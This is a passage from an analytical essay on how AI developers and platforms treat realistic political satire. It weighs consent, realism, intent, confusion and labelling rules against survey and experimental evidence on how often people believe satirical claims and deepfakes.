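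By March 2026 OpenAI was blocking depictions of public figures in Sora unless the person had joined a feature called characters. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that people who set up a character of themselves could choose who used it, withdraw permission, and see and delete any video that included it, including other users' drafts. They could also turn on stricter settings that limited "embarrassing situations". The rain clip would have needed the senator's cooperation, and the senator could have deleted it if they objected to it. Such a rule lets politicians allow only the satire of themselves that they like.

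OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026, one day after publishing those rules, that it would close Sora and would not offer video generation in ChatGPT either, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for developers' access. The rules no longer govern a product, but they still show how a large developer handled realistic video.

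### Rules on campaigning

OpenAI's usage policies also forbid political campaigning and election interference. OpenAI's undated help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The messages can be written, audio or visual, and the advocacy can be "direct or implied". The restrictions apply to all users, not only official campaigns.

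Much satire of candidates implies that people should not vote for them, so the definition could cover a lot of comedy. The word "scaled" protects most satirists, because a person who asks for one cartoon of a candidate is not producing messages at scale, but someone who asks for two hundred versions, each adapted to a different town, probably is. Connecting the model to software that posts them automatically would also break the rule. OpenAI does not say how many items amount to scale, or whether a senator who is not currently running counts as a candidate.

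The help page lists fake endorsements and "deceptive synthetic media" as examples of prohibited content. Satirists often use mock endorsements, and the page does not distinguish these from fraudulent ones. The word "deceptive" may exempt obvious jokes from the ban on synthetic media, but the page does not qualify "endorsements" in the same way.

OpenAI says it limits some campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reason for caution about persuasion in general, but it gives little guidance on a cartoon that works the same way as a newspaper cartoon from 1950.

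### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* handles political material differently from the company's usage policies. The 27 October 2025 version allows persuasive political content for a broad audience but bars content tailored to manipulate particular people or groups. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the ban on targeted manipulation among the platform-level rules in an earlier version, which users could not override. The October 2025 text adds a commitment that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.

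The two documents therefore restrict different things. The model could write a satirical leaflet about a candidate if it were meant for a broad audience, but distributing a thousand copies could count as scaled campaign messaging. A single satirical message written to exploit one voter's fears would break the *Model Spec* even though it isn't scaled. Neither of these rules depends on whether anyone would believe the joke.

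Under the October 2025 version, the model also should not ask users about their intentions merely to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a person planning to deceive voters can easily answer "it's satire". But it makes any rule that depends on the maker's motive hard to apply inside the model. The model can still judge how realistic the requested output would be, where the absurdity appears and whether a stranger would notice it, which is the kind of information a confusion test relies on.

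OpenAI's examples of model errors also include sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that then spreads through social media. Satire falls outside this category because it is inaccurate on purpose and at the user's request, although someone who sees it on social media may end up with the same false belief.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

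Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the basic commitments and the order of authority unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. For satire, a model needs guidance on the deadpan clip that its maker thinks is funny and a third of viewers might believe. It needs little help with a cartoon of a senator arresting a cloud, or with a request for a clip that will fool voters on election day.

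The new version also has guidance on using context such as past conversations. This could help a model recognise a regular comedy writer, but not predict who will later see the work.

Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as consisting of principles and rules of action, and the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models as emphasising character and virtue. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh benefits, including creative ones, against considerations such as how likely, severe and reversible any harm would be, how many people it would affect and how directly Claude would cause it. Anthropic also suggests imagining all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would work best as a general policy.

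This is structured like a multi-factor test, but the factors concern harm in general. Confusion matters only because it may lead to harm, so a mistaken belief about the date of an election would count for far more than one about a rain ban. Trademark law's factors do not make that distinction, but a rule for satire should. Anthropic also limits the constitution's honesty standards to sincere assertions, so Claude does not lie by writing a mock news report on request. A later reader may still think somebody meant the report sincerely.

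### Intent, consent and elections at other developers

Several other policies mainly restrict content meant to deceive. Google's December 2024 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure "in order to deceive". Satire made without deceptive intent does not break that rule, even if many people believe it. Google may also make exceptions for artistic work and for content whose public benefits outweigh its harms. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy similarly bans political content designed to mislead voters, including synthetic media of political figures.

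These rules are generous to satirists and resemble the actual-malice requirement in defamation law. But they fail to cover the sincere satirist whose clip deceives people by accident. The Belgian party behind the fake Trump speech might well have complied with both policies.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (April 2025) bans intentionally deceiving people, including by impersonating someone without consent, authorisation or legal right. A satirist may well have a "legal right" to impersonate a politician, but a court can take years to decide whether a particular joke is lawful.

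xAI, which makes the Grok models, has asked less of its users. Its policy of January 2025 told them to obey the law, including people's rights of privacy and publicity, and specifically banned pornographic depictions of real people. It had no separate test for a realistic but non-sexual fake of a politician. The rain clip would have been acceptable unless some law forbade it.

In 2024, the terms of the image generator Midjourney barred users from making images for political campaigns or trying to influence an election. Before that, Midjourney had blocked pictures of China's leader, Xi Jinping, while allowing those of other leaders. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the company's founder, David Holz, had defended the block by arguing that access to the technology for people in China mattered more than the ability to make satire. A ban on one named politician applies regardless of consent,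 realism or confusion. It also gives the most protection to the leaders least tolerant of criticism, which a rule based on confusion would at least avoid.

### Platforms

Platforms see the work after its maker has posted it, so they can consider the caption, the account and the replies. They differ in how much their rules rely on that information.

The April 2023 version of X's policy on synthetic and manipulated media applied to media that was deceptively altered or presented and was likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. It exempted memes, satire, cartoons and animations unless they caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". Whether satire was exempt therefore depended on how its audience understood it.

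X did not explain what made confusion significant. The test could have depended on the percentage of viewers misled, the total number misled or the seriousness of their mistake. These measures can conflict. If 100 million people saw a clip and 2% believed it, two million people would be misled, but a trademark court would consider 2% a very low rate.

X has a separate policy for parody accounts, which since April 2025 has required them to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake" and to avoid using the same profile picture as the person they imitate. The rule mainly prevents source confusion, since readers can tell that the person does not run the account. It does less to prevent factual confusion, because the account name can disappear when somebody reposts a clip.

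Meta's public satire exception grew out of a case before its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. A Facebook user had posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating figure cannot choose between two buttons. The figure had a Turkish flag for a face, and the buttons carried incompatible claims, one denying the Armenian genocide and the other justifying it. Facebook removed the post as hate speech. In May 2021 the Board overturned the removal because the user was mocking the Turkish government's position. The Board also found that Facebook had a satire exception missing from its public rules, and told the company to publish it and give reviewers enough time and local knowledge to apply it.

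The published exception allows otherwise forbidden content if its maker is mocking or criticising the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else in order to do so. It therefore depends on the target, and a reviewer who misreads the target will remove the post even if the post misleads no one about any event. The exception was designed for hateful language, so it doesn't help reviewers judge the rain clip, which isn't offensive but may still fool people.

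In January 2020, Meta announced a separate rule for fakes. It would remove a video if AI had altered it in ways that were not apparent to an average person and would likely mislead someone into thinking the subject had said words they never said. Parody and satire were exempt. The rule was a fairly complete confusion test because it specified an audience, how likely confusion had to be, and what kind of mistake counted. But it covered only speech in AI-altered videos.

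The Oversight Board examined those limits in February 2024. Someone had edited real footage of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, looping it so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. The Board agreed that the video could stay up because it wasn't made with AI and misrepresented what Biden did rather than what he said. The Board also thought the edit was too obvious to mislead an average user. But it called the policy incoherent and recommended extending it to audio and fabricated actions, and labelling most fakes instead of removing them.

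Meta largely agreed, and in April 2024 it announced that it would stop removing videos under the old rule and would label AI-made content more widely, with a more prominent label on content that posed a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. The change suits satire reasonably well, since a satirical work flagged by mistake is now labeled instead of removed.

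A broad harassment rule can still lead a platform to remove a joke that confuses nobody. In 2024 Meta removed an altered poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber* that put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on the two leads. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board took up the case, and the Board criticised the company for enforcing its bullying rule too strictly against political satire.

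Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. Clearly unrealistic work, such as animation, is exempt. The rule has no general exception for satire, so creators must still disclose a realistic synthetic clip that satirizes a public figure.

YouTube also lets people request the removal of AI-made content that imitates their face or voice. When it introduced the process in 2024, it listed several considerations that it would weigh:

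- whether the creator disclosed that the content was altered or synthetic;
- whether viewers could uniquely identify the person;
- how realistic the content was;
- whether it was parody or satire, or had other value to the public;
- whether it showed a public figure in sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

YouTube's policy is the closest of these to *Polaroid*. Realism corresponds to similarity, disclosure corresponds to a disclaimer, and no single consideration is decisive. But YouTube does not publish how it weighs them or require evidence that viewers were actually misled. It also lists parody as a separate consideration, so a reviewer could credit a clip for being satire without checking whether viewers recognised it as such.

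### How the triggers apply to different media

The table groups these rules by trigger. Some rules have more than one.

| Trigger | Examples, with the date of the version | Information needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent | OpenAI on editing pictures (July 2025) and on Sora (March 2026, product closed); Meta's Llama 4 policy (April 2025) | Whether the senator agreed |
| Realism | YouTube's disclosure rule (March 2024) | How lifelike the work is |
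| Intent to deceive | Google (December 2024); Anthropic's usage policy (September 2025) | What the maker wants |
| Likely or possible confusion | OpenAI's usage policies (November 2026); X on synthetic media (April 2023); Meta's former video rule (January 2020) | What the audience will believe |
| Missing label | X on parody accounts (April 2025); YouTube's disclosure rule (March 2024) | What viewers can see beside the work |
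| Campaigning or targeting voters | OpenAI on campaigning (undated); Midjourney (2024); OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) | Who will receive it, and on what scale |

Realism is the easiest of these to judge from the output alone, which may explain why companies often use it as a substitute for confusion. It is an imperfect substitute, because a photorealistic picture of a senator riding a dragon will fool almost nobody, while a plain paragraph in the style of a news agency can fool many people.

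Most of the rules treat written satire more leniently than pictures or sound. OpenAI's likeness rule refers to images and voices, and X's rule on synthetic media does not apply to ordinary written posts. The rules pay closest attention to video. OpenAI said it had made Sora's rules tighter than those for still images because video is more realistic and adds motion and audio. Meta's 2024 disclosure rule required users to identify photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they had digitally made or altered. It did not require this for still images, which Meta planned to label by detecting technical markers. OpenAI's campaigning rule is unusual because it covers written, audio and visual messages.

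Treating text leniently makes sense if the main worry is forged recordings, because readers know that anyone can type a quotation, but it makes less sense if the worry is false belief in general. The *Dallas Observer* and *Esquire* both misled some readers with only an article and a few pictures, and an AI model can write such an article in seconds.

The policies that rely on confusion leave out much of what a trademark court would require. OpenAI and X do not specify whose understanding counts, whether reviewers should judge the original post or a cropped copy, how many people must be mistaken, or what evidence would settle a dispute. Meta's former rule at least referred to an average person. Without those details, reviewers can use the same wording to decide that nobody would believe the rain clip if they find it funny, or that people would believe it if they find it alarming.

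## Surveys of how many people believe claims that began as satire

Researchers have rarely measured how many people satire misleads, so companies whose rules depend on confusion have to guess. Anecdotes about readers who fell for The Onion are common, but they don't show how often this happens. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023) gave what they believe was the first estimate based on a wide range of real political satire.

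### A survey of 120 false claims

In 2019, the three Ohio State University researchers were tracking what Americans believed about political news. They had not planned to study satire, but satirical articles kept appearing among the most widely shared false stories. The polling company YouGov surveyed a panel for them every two weeks for six months. For each of the 12 rounds, the team chose ten popular false stories based on counts of Facebook likes, comments and shares. Of these 120 falsehoods, 48 came from satirical sites such as The Onion and the conservative-leaning Babylon Bee.

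The team rewrote each article as a plain statement, with no joke, picture or source. A mock headline about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, became the statement that she had claimed not to speak English in order to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. Respondents saw only the statements, not the articles, and rated each one on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

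The panel began with 1,204 people, but the analysis covers only 480. The team kept only Democrats and Republicans so that it could compare the parties, and it dropped anyone with missing answers. Nearly half of those who remained were 60 or older.

On average, 7% of respondents called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for the other falsehoods. The figures for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%.

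Many more people leaned towards believing the satirical claims than rated them "definitely true". The average rating was 2.35 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with a standard deviation of 0.83. These figures imply that roughly 37% of answers were 3s, on top of the 7% that were 4s. Many of the people who answered 3 may have been guessing, but they would have counted as believers in a survey that asked for a simple yes or no.

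### Subtracting insincere answers

Some people call a claim true because it makes the other party look bad, whether or not they believe it. Researchers call this expressive responding. To estimate how common it was, Poulsen and colleagues used another of their surveys, from the weeks after the 2020 election, which included false statements they had made up. Nobody had been circulating these claims, yet on average about 4% of respondents called them definitely true (the range was about 2% to 5%). The team therefore doubts that a figure of 5% or less reflects sincere belief.

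The invented claims do the same job as the control in a trademark survey. Subtracting their 4% gives a rough equivalent of net confusion:

| | Satirical claims | Other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 48 | 72 |
| Average "definitely true" | 7% | 9% |
| Average after subtracting 4% | 3 points | 5 points |
| Highest "definitely true" | about 16% | about 20% |
| Highest after subtracting 4% | about 12 points | about 16 points |

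The subtraction is only rough because the control came from a different survey, without random assignment. The control group answered more than a year later, just after a bitter election, when partisans may have been more eager to make the other side look bad. The invented claims may also have been more or less plausible than the satirical ones. Some people may believe a plausible invention, so the 4% probably includes some sincere mistakes. A better control for the senator's rain ban would be an equally odd announcement by the same senator, invented for the survey and shown to a random half of the respondents.

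The highest figure is also uncertain. Poulsen and colleagues analysed 50,926 answers, or about 424 for each claim, so a result of 16% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chance probably also raised the highest of the 48 results, so the true excess for that claim may well be below 12 points.

Under the rule of thumb in trademark cases, an average of 3 points would count against a finding of confusion, and 12 would fall in the disputed range between 10 and 15. But trademark surveys show the product to everyone in the test group, whereas these percentages include people who had never come across the story. If one person in five had heard about the rain ban, and those people accounted for the whole 3-point excess, then 15% of them would believe it. An AI company deciding whether to make a clip needs to know the rate of belief among people who see it, which could be several times the national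 rate.

### Party, flattering claims and Facebook

Respondents believed satirical claims slightly less than other falsehoods, even after the researchers adjusted for party, education and other characteristics. The difference was 0.07 points on the four-point scale.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe falsehoods in general, but the gap was 0.22 points narrower for claims that came from satire. The study cites earlier evidence that the two parties understand humour equally well.

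The researchers also looked at claims that favoured a respondent's own party. Ten paid online workers, half from each party, judged which party each claim would help if it were true. As expected, respondents more readily believed claims that helped their own party, but they were better at rejecting satirical claims that favoured their party than neutral satirical claims. The researchers suggest that people find jokes in their favour funnier and so dismiss them as jokes. Because respondents saw only a plain statement of each claim, this explanation works only if they had met the original joke or could still recognise one in the rewritten version.

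Belief in individual claims sometimes differed widely from the average. About 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats said it was definitely true that Representative Ilhan Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act, a claim that came from a satirical Babylon Bee article. The parties hardly differed over an invented proposal to make unmarried men in Alabama have vasectomies, which 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans believed. A national figure can therefore be low even when belief is high among a politician's opponents, so a survey of the rain clip should report each party separately.

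Belief also rose with the number of likes, comments and shares a story had received on Facebook, and the link was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 of these interactions, people's usual scepticism towards satirical claims disappeared. Wide sharing may make a claim seem true, since people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, or people may share satire more when it is believable. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, people are most likely to believe the satire that spreads most widely. Even the least popular story in the study had 13,450 interactions, far more than most jokes get, so the averages may not apply to ordinary satire.

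### Believing a claim and missing a joke

The team had already published some of its results in 2019 in an article for the general public, Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*, which gives figures for particular sites. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 falsehoods from The Babylon Bee. Nine falsehoods came from The Onion, and almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law. These figures are higher than the 7% average because they cover only the most widely believed claims and the party more inclined to believe them.

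The article concludes that members of both parties failed to recognise The Babylon Bee as satire. The survey could not show this, because respondents had no way of knowing where the claims came from. A regular reader could recognise the original piece as satire and still believe its claim when it was restated plainly without the source. The article's example of a difficult claim is that John Bolton, then the national security adviser, described an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans". He could believably have said this if the reader doesn't know that the claim came from The Onion.

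The survey presented the claims without the humour, so it measured factual confusion about the claims rather than how many people would misunderstand the satire itself. Poulsen and colleagues accept that removing the humour may have made the claims more plausible and inflated the results. But satire often reaches people in this form, when a friend or a commentator repeats it as fact. The figures are a better guide to how people respond to satirical claims repeated out of context than to how readers react on the satirist's own website.

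The researchers list other limits. Their respondents were not a random sample of Americans, and the analysis shows which beliefs and habits go together but not whether one causes another. All the satire was written news, so the results give little indication of how many people would believe a cloned voice or a realistic video.

### Viewers who misread Stephen Colbert

An older study helps distinguish believing that an event happened from mistaking the target of a joke. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative television pundit and almost never stepped out of character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 undergraduates at a large midwestern university a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviewed Amy Goodman of the left-wing news programme *Democracy Now!* about the Iraq war. He introduced her as a "super liberal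 lefty" and declared that conservatives were right and liberals wrong.

More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals, and that he personally disliked liberalism. But conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny.

The researchers combined three five-point questions into a score for how sincere people thought Colbert was. Each step to the right on a seven-point political scale added about 0.38 to the score. Women's scores were about 1.6 higher than those of men with similar views and viewing habits. Regular viewers of the programme were less likely to think he was sincere, which suggests that familiarity helps people recognise the satire.

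These results describe a trend among students who took part for extra credit, so they don't show what share of American conservatives misread Colbert. The researchers attribute the misreading to his deadpan style, but everyone watched the same clip. Testing that explanation would have required a second group to watch a comedian who made his own views clear.

LaMarre said in an interview, WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, that conservatives understood that Colbert's programme was satire and that he was parodying a conservative, but thought his real target was liberals. This corrected press reports that had taken the study to mean that conservatives did not realise he was joking.

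These viewers were wrong about Colbert's politics but not about any event. In a survey about the rain clip, researchers should therefore ask whether the senator really announced the ban and, separately, whom the clip is mocking. A company should not restrict the clip just because people disagree about whom it mocks.

### Later surveys

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) is the largest recent survey. It tested 40,765 people in 21 countries in January and February 2024 for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Respondents played an online game in which they marked 28 claims, laid out as social media posts, as true or false. They correctly called satirical claims false 71% of the time, more often than any other kind of false content. The figure for deliberate disinformation was 64%.

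Scores on satire varied more between countries than scores on any other type of claim, from 82% correct in Finland to 57% in Brazil. People aged 65 and over scored 10 points higher than the youngest adults. Graduates scored 7 points higher than people with little or no education, and the highest earners scored 8 points higher than the lowest.

If 71% of the answers were right, 29% were wrong, which looks far worse than the 7% in the American study. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. People in the game had to choose true or false, even if they didn't know. If 58% of them had guessed at random and everyone else had known the answer, 29% of the answers would still have been wrong. Respondents also called true claims false 44% of the time, so they were clearly often unsure. Counting everyone who leaned towards "true" would have raised the American figure to roughly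 44%, higher than the 29% in the game.

The game also gave respondents few of the usual clues. Every post carried the label "News", and none showed that a claim came from a satirical site. The game included only six satirical claims, two each on health, the environment and international affairs. The researchers left out claims about the participating countries, so nobody judged satire of their own politicians. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote some of the true claims and disinformation, but none of the satire.

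Lesher and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of their own ability to spot false content. Those who felt confident scored 61%, and those who did not feel confident scored 60%. They warn against relying on surveys that ask people whether they have seen false content, because people can see it without realizing it is false.

This warning applies to a poll published shortly before the US midterm elections. Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* on 14 October that 40% of voters said AI-made campaign advertisements had fooled them. In a version on the website of KSHB, a Kansas City television station, Rafferty's headline gave the figure as 43%. Voters can report being fooled only if they later found out, so the poll would miss anyone who still believed a fake. It could also include people who were briefly fooled before seeing the joke, which is how The Onion thinks parody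 should work. The question covered AI advertising in general, so a voter deceived by fabricated footage in an attack advertisement would count the same as one who missed a joke.

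## Experiments on recognising satire and faked political video

The surveys show that some people believe claims that began as satire, but they don't show which feature of a joke misled them. Experiments can help identify that feature because researchers can change one at a time, for example by showing one group an item with a label and another group the same item without it.

### Labels on written satire

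Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, the Ohio State researchers who asked Americans about 120 false claims, also tested three warnings for false posts on social media. One reported that fact-checkers had found the post inaccurate, one came from other users, and one identified the source as a satirical site. The satire label worked best. Their Nieman Lab article, *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019), reports that people were less likely to believe or share a story with this label, thought its source less credible, and valued the warning.

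Garrett suspected that the satire label worked because knowing that an article was a joke explains the whole article. Readers who learn only that a claim is false may still wonder who decided that and why.

Many readers recognise satirical headlines without a label. Players of an online game called Unfun.me rated how likely various headlines were to be serious. According to *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (2019), they consistently mistook 8% of the satirical headlines for real news, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade". They also took 10% of the serious headlines for satire.

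These are percentages of headlines, not of people, so they can't be compared with the 7% of respondents in the panel survey who firmly believed the average satirical claim. Unlike someone scrolling through a feed, the players also knew that some headlines would be jokes. The game measured whether players could identify the type of article, and a player could take the Baltimore headline for real news but still doubt its claim.

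### A fake Obama, cut three ways

In a well-known deepfake voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". Partway through, Peele appears on screen beside the fake Obama, revealing the trick, and the video ends with a warning about deepfakes.

In an experiment with 2,005 British adults, researchers showed each person one of three versions of this video and then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

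| Version | People | "Yes" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with Peele's reveal | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Cutting the reveal did not clearly make people more likely to believe the insult, since the small differences in "yes" answers could easily be chance. But it did make them less sure, as the share answering "don't know" was 8 to 9 percentage points higher for the short clips than for the full video.

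Every group in the experiment saw a video, so it cannot show how many people would have said "yes" without seeing one. The group that saw the full video can serve as a rough control, since those viewers saw how the trick worked. Measured against that group, net confusion was about zero. Some of those who said "yes" may have been thinking of private conversations, because the question asked whether Obama had "ever" used the word.

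The researchers also found that uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. The short clips' effect on trust through uncertainty was tiny, about 0.015 points on a four-point scale.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to what happens when someone reposts the senator's announcement of a rain ban without its ending. The result is fairly reassuring, but it comes from one old video containing an insult that most people would find out of character. The experiment also shows why a survey about the rain clip should report "don't know" answers separately. A voter left unsure whether the senator banned rain has not been deceived but is still worse informed.

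### The same scandal as video, audio, text and comedy

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, compared video with other ways of spreading the same falsehood. They worked with a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren and scripted several small scandals based on real cases of politicians caught on an open microphone. They wanted the lines to sound plausible, so the experiment did not test satire.

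In an autumn 2020 experiment, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans saw a feed of real stories about Democratic presidential candidates. Some also saw a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text headline or a comic skit. The skit made clear that the performer was an impersonator. Others saw a genuine attack advertisement or nothing extra.

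Nieman Lab quotes the results from an early version of the paper. The percentages are for people who were more confident than not that the item was real:

| Form of the scandal | Thought it was probably real | Difference from the skit |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 47% | 17 points |
| Audio | 48% | 18 points |
| Text headline | 43% | 13 points |
| Comic skit | 30% | (none) |

*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, gives slightly lower final figures of 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text. In both versions, video was no more deceptive than a headline.

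The skit is the most useful part of the experiment for a rule on satire, because it resembles a television impression. Of the people who saw it, 30% leaned towards thinking it was real. Some of them may have recognised the performer as an actor but assumed she was re-enacting something Warren had done, in which case they were confused about the event and not the recording. Subtracting that 30% from the other figures would then remove some genuine confusion, so the differences in the table may be too small.

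The finding on text is a problem for AI companies that restrict images and voices but not written articles. If a headline misleads as many people as a video, a rule that covers only video omits an equally misleading format. However, the experiment used the video technology of 2020, and newer fakes may mislead more people than text does.

The deepfake also lowered people's feelings towards Warren by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with seeing nothing. Genuine attack advertisements had a similar effect. A satirist would want that effect too, so it is weak evidence that anyone was confused.

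### Video and voices from newer models

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested clips that look much more like the rain announcement. Each showed one person speaking straight to the camera, at an official event or in a studio. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1. People correctly identified 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips.

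In the paper subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", people labelled 52.6% of the fake clips as fake, but only 24% of the real ones. The subtitle goes a little too far, because the two figures would have been about the same if people had been guessing. Still, 47.4% of the fakes passed as real, and a political clip that fooled people at that rate could do a lot of damage.

The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, captions or logos, so viewers had no joke to notice. The test measured only whether people thought a recording was authentic. Someone might think the rain clip looked like real footage and still realise, on hearing the words, that no senator can ban rain.

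The researchers made the clips of official statements with only freely downloadable models, because the commercial platform they used restricted such content. If a company refuses to make the rain clip, its user may therefore just switch to another model, which can produce footage that is hard to identify as fake.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) compared ways of making fake video. People correctly identified as fake 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended a real scene beyond the edge of the frame, and 43% of those generated from a written description. They therefore accepted 57% of the text-generated clips as real, close to the 64% they accepted of real footage.

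Some of this difference may come from the three generators used, and the clips showed historical scenes, films and nature instead of politicians. But the result raises doubts about policies that restrict editing a photograph of a public figure more tightly than generating one from a written description, because the generated version could be harder to spot.

Cloned voices can also pass as human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested voices the listeners did not know and notes that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. The senator's staff might notice something wrong with the rain announcement, but most voters have heard the senator only a few times and would have less to compare it with.

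People who overestimate their ability to spot fakes may help them spread. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 pairs of real and AI-generated videos on health, the environment and entertainment, with fakes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Overconfidence in telling them apart correlated with a greater intention to share, but this does not show that reducing overconfidence would reduce sharing.

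### "Made with AI" and "this is satire"

An AI label describes how someone made a work, while a satire label warns the audience that the maker didn't mean it literally. Either label can apply without the other. A cartoonist can draw the rain ban by hand, and a campaign can use a cloned voice to read out a senator's real policy. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that labelling should depend less on whether someone used AI than on whether its use materially changes how people should understand the content.

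In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Each person saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The researchers measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

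In the first experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a "Manipulated" label and 0.23 for a "False" label. The "Manipulated" and "False" labels also made people less likely to say they would share the post, but the AI label had no clear effect on this. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI disclosure with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

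These effects are all small, but people evidently took "AI-generated" as a hint that the claim was false, although the label does not mean that. The inference happened to be right because every image in the study was misleading, but it would be wrong for the campaign with the cloned voice and the real policy.

The label "manipulated" reduced belief more, but it would be unfair to many satirists. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites earlier work in which people understood "AI generated" correctly but thought that "manipulated" and "deepfake" implied an intent to mislead. A satire label can warn people not to believe the claim without implying that its maker is committing fraud.

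AI labels also reduce a video's influence less than one might expect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Two of the experiments used a secretly filmed confession by John Carter, a fictional local official who had taken a bribe. Some people saw a version with an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

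The table shows how many people in the second experiment thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason:

| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Control | 10.4% | (not tested) | (not tested) |

The specific warning helped a great deal, but 47.1% of the people who saw it still relied on the deepfake. Among everyone who saw the deepfake after either warning and accepted that it was fake, 44.7% still relied on it. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each, so the 47.1% has a margin of error of about 17 points, but the third experiment gave a similar result. It used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and a specific warning reduced belief based on the video from 87.5% to 56.0%.

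The result is not necessarily irrational, because the warning told people only that the recording was fake, not that Carter was innocent. Since he was fictional, they had no other evidence about him, and some may have treated the video as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the set-up could have affected the answers. Viewers judging a real senator could draw on what they already knew.

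Other experiments also show that making people doubt a recording does not necessarily make them ignore what it shows. In one experiment with about 1,000 people, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that a warning affected whether people thought a video was fake much more than whether they thought its information was reliable. *From AI labels to trust* found that an AI label made videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on plans to share them.

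The evidence on text is mixed. In a British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated content as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a study of 1,601 Americans, AI-written messages about public policy moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points with or without an AI label. That is reasonable, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. It also means that an AI label would do little to weaken the opinion behind a piece of satire, and most satirists would want that opinion to keep its force.

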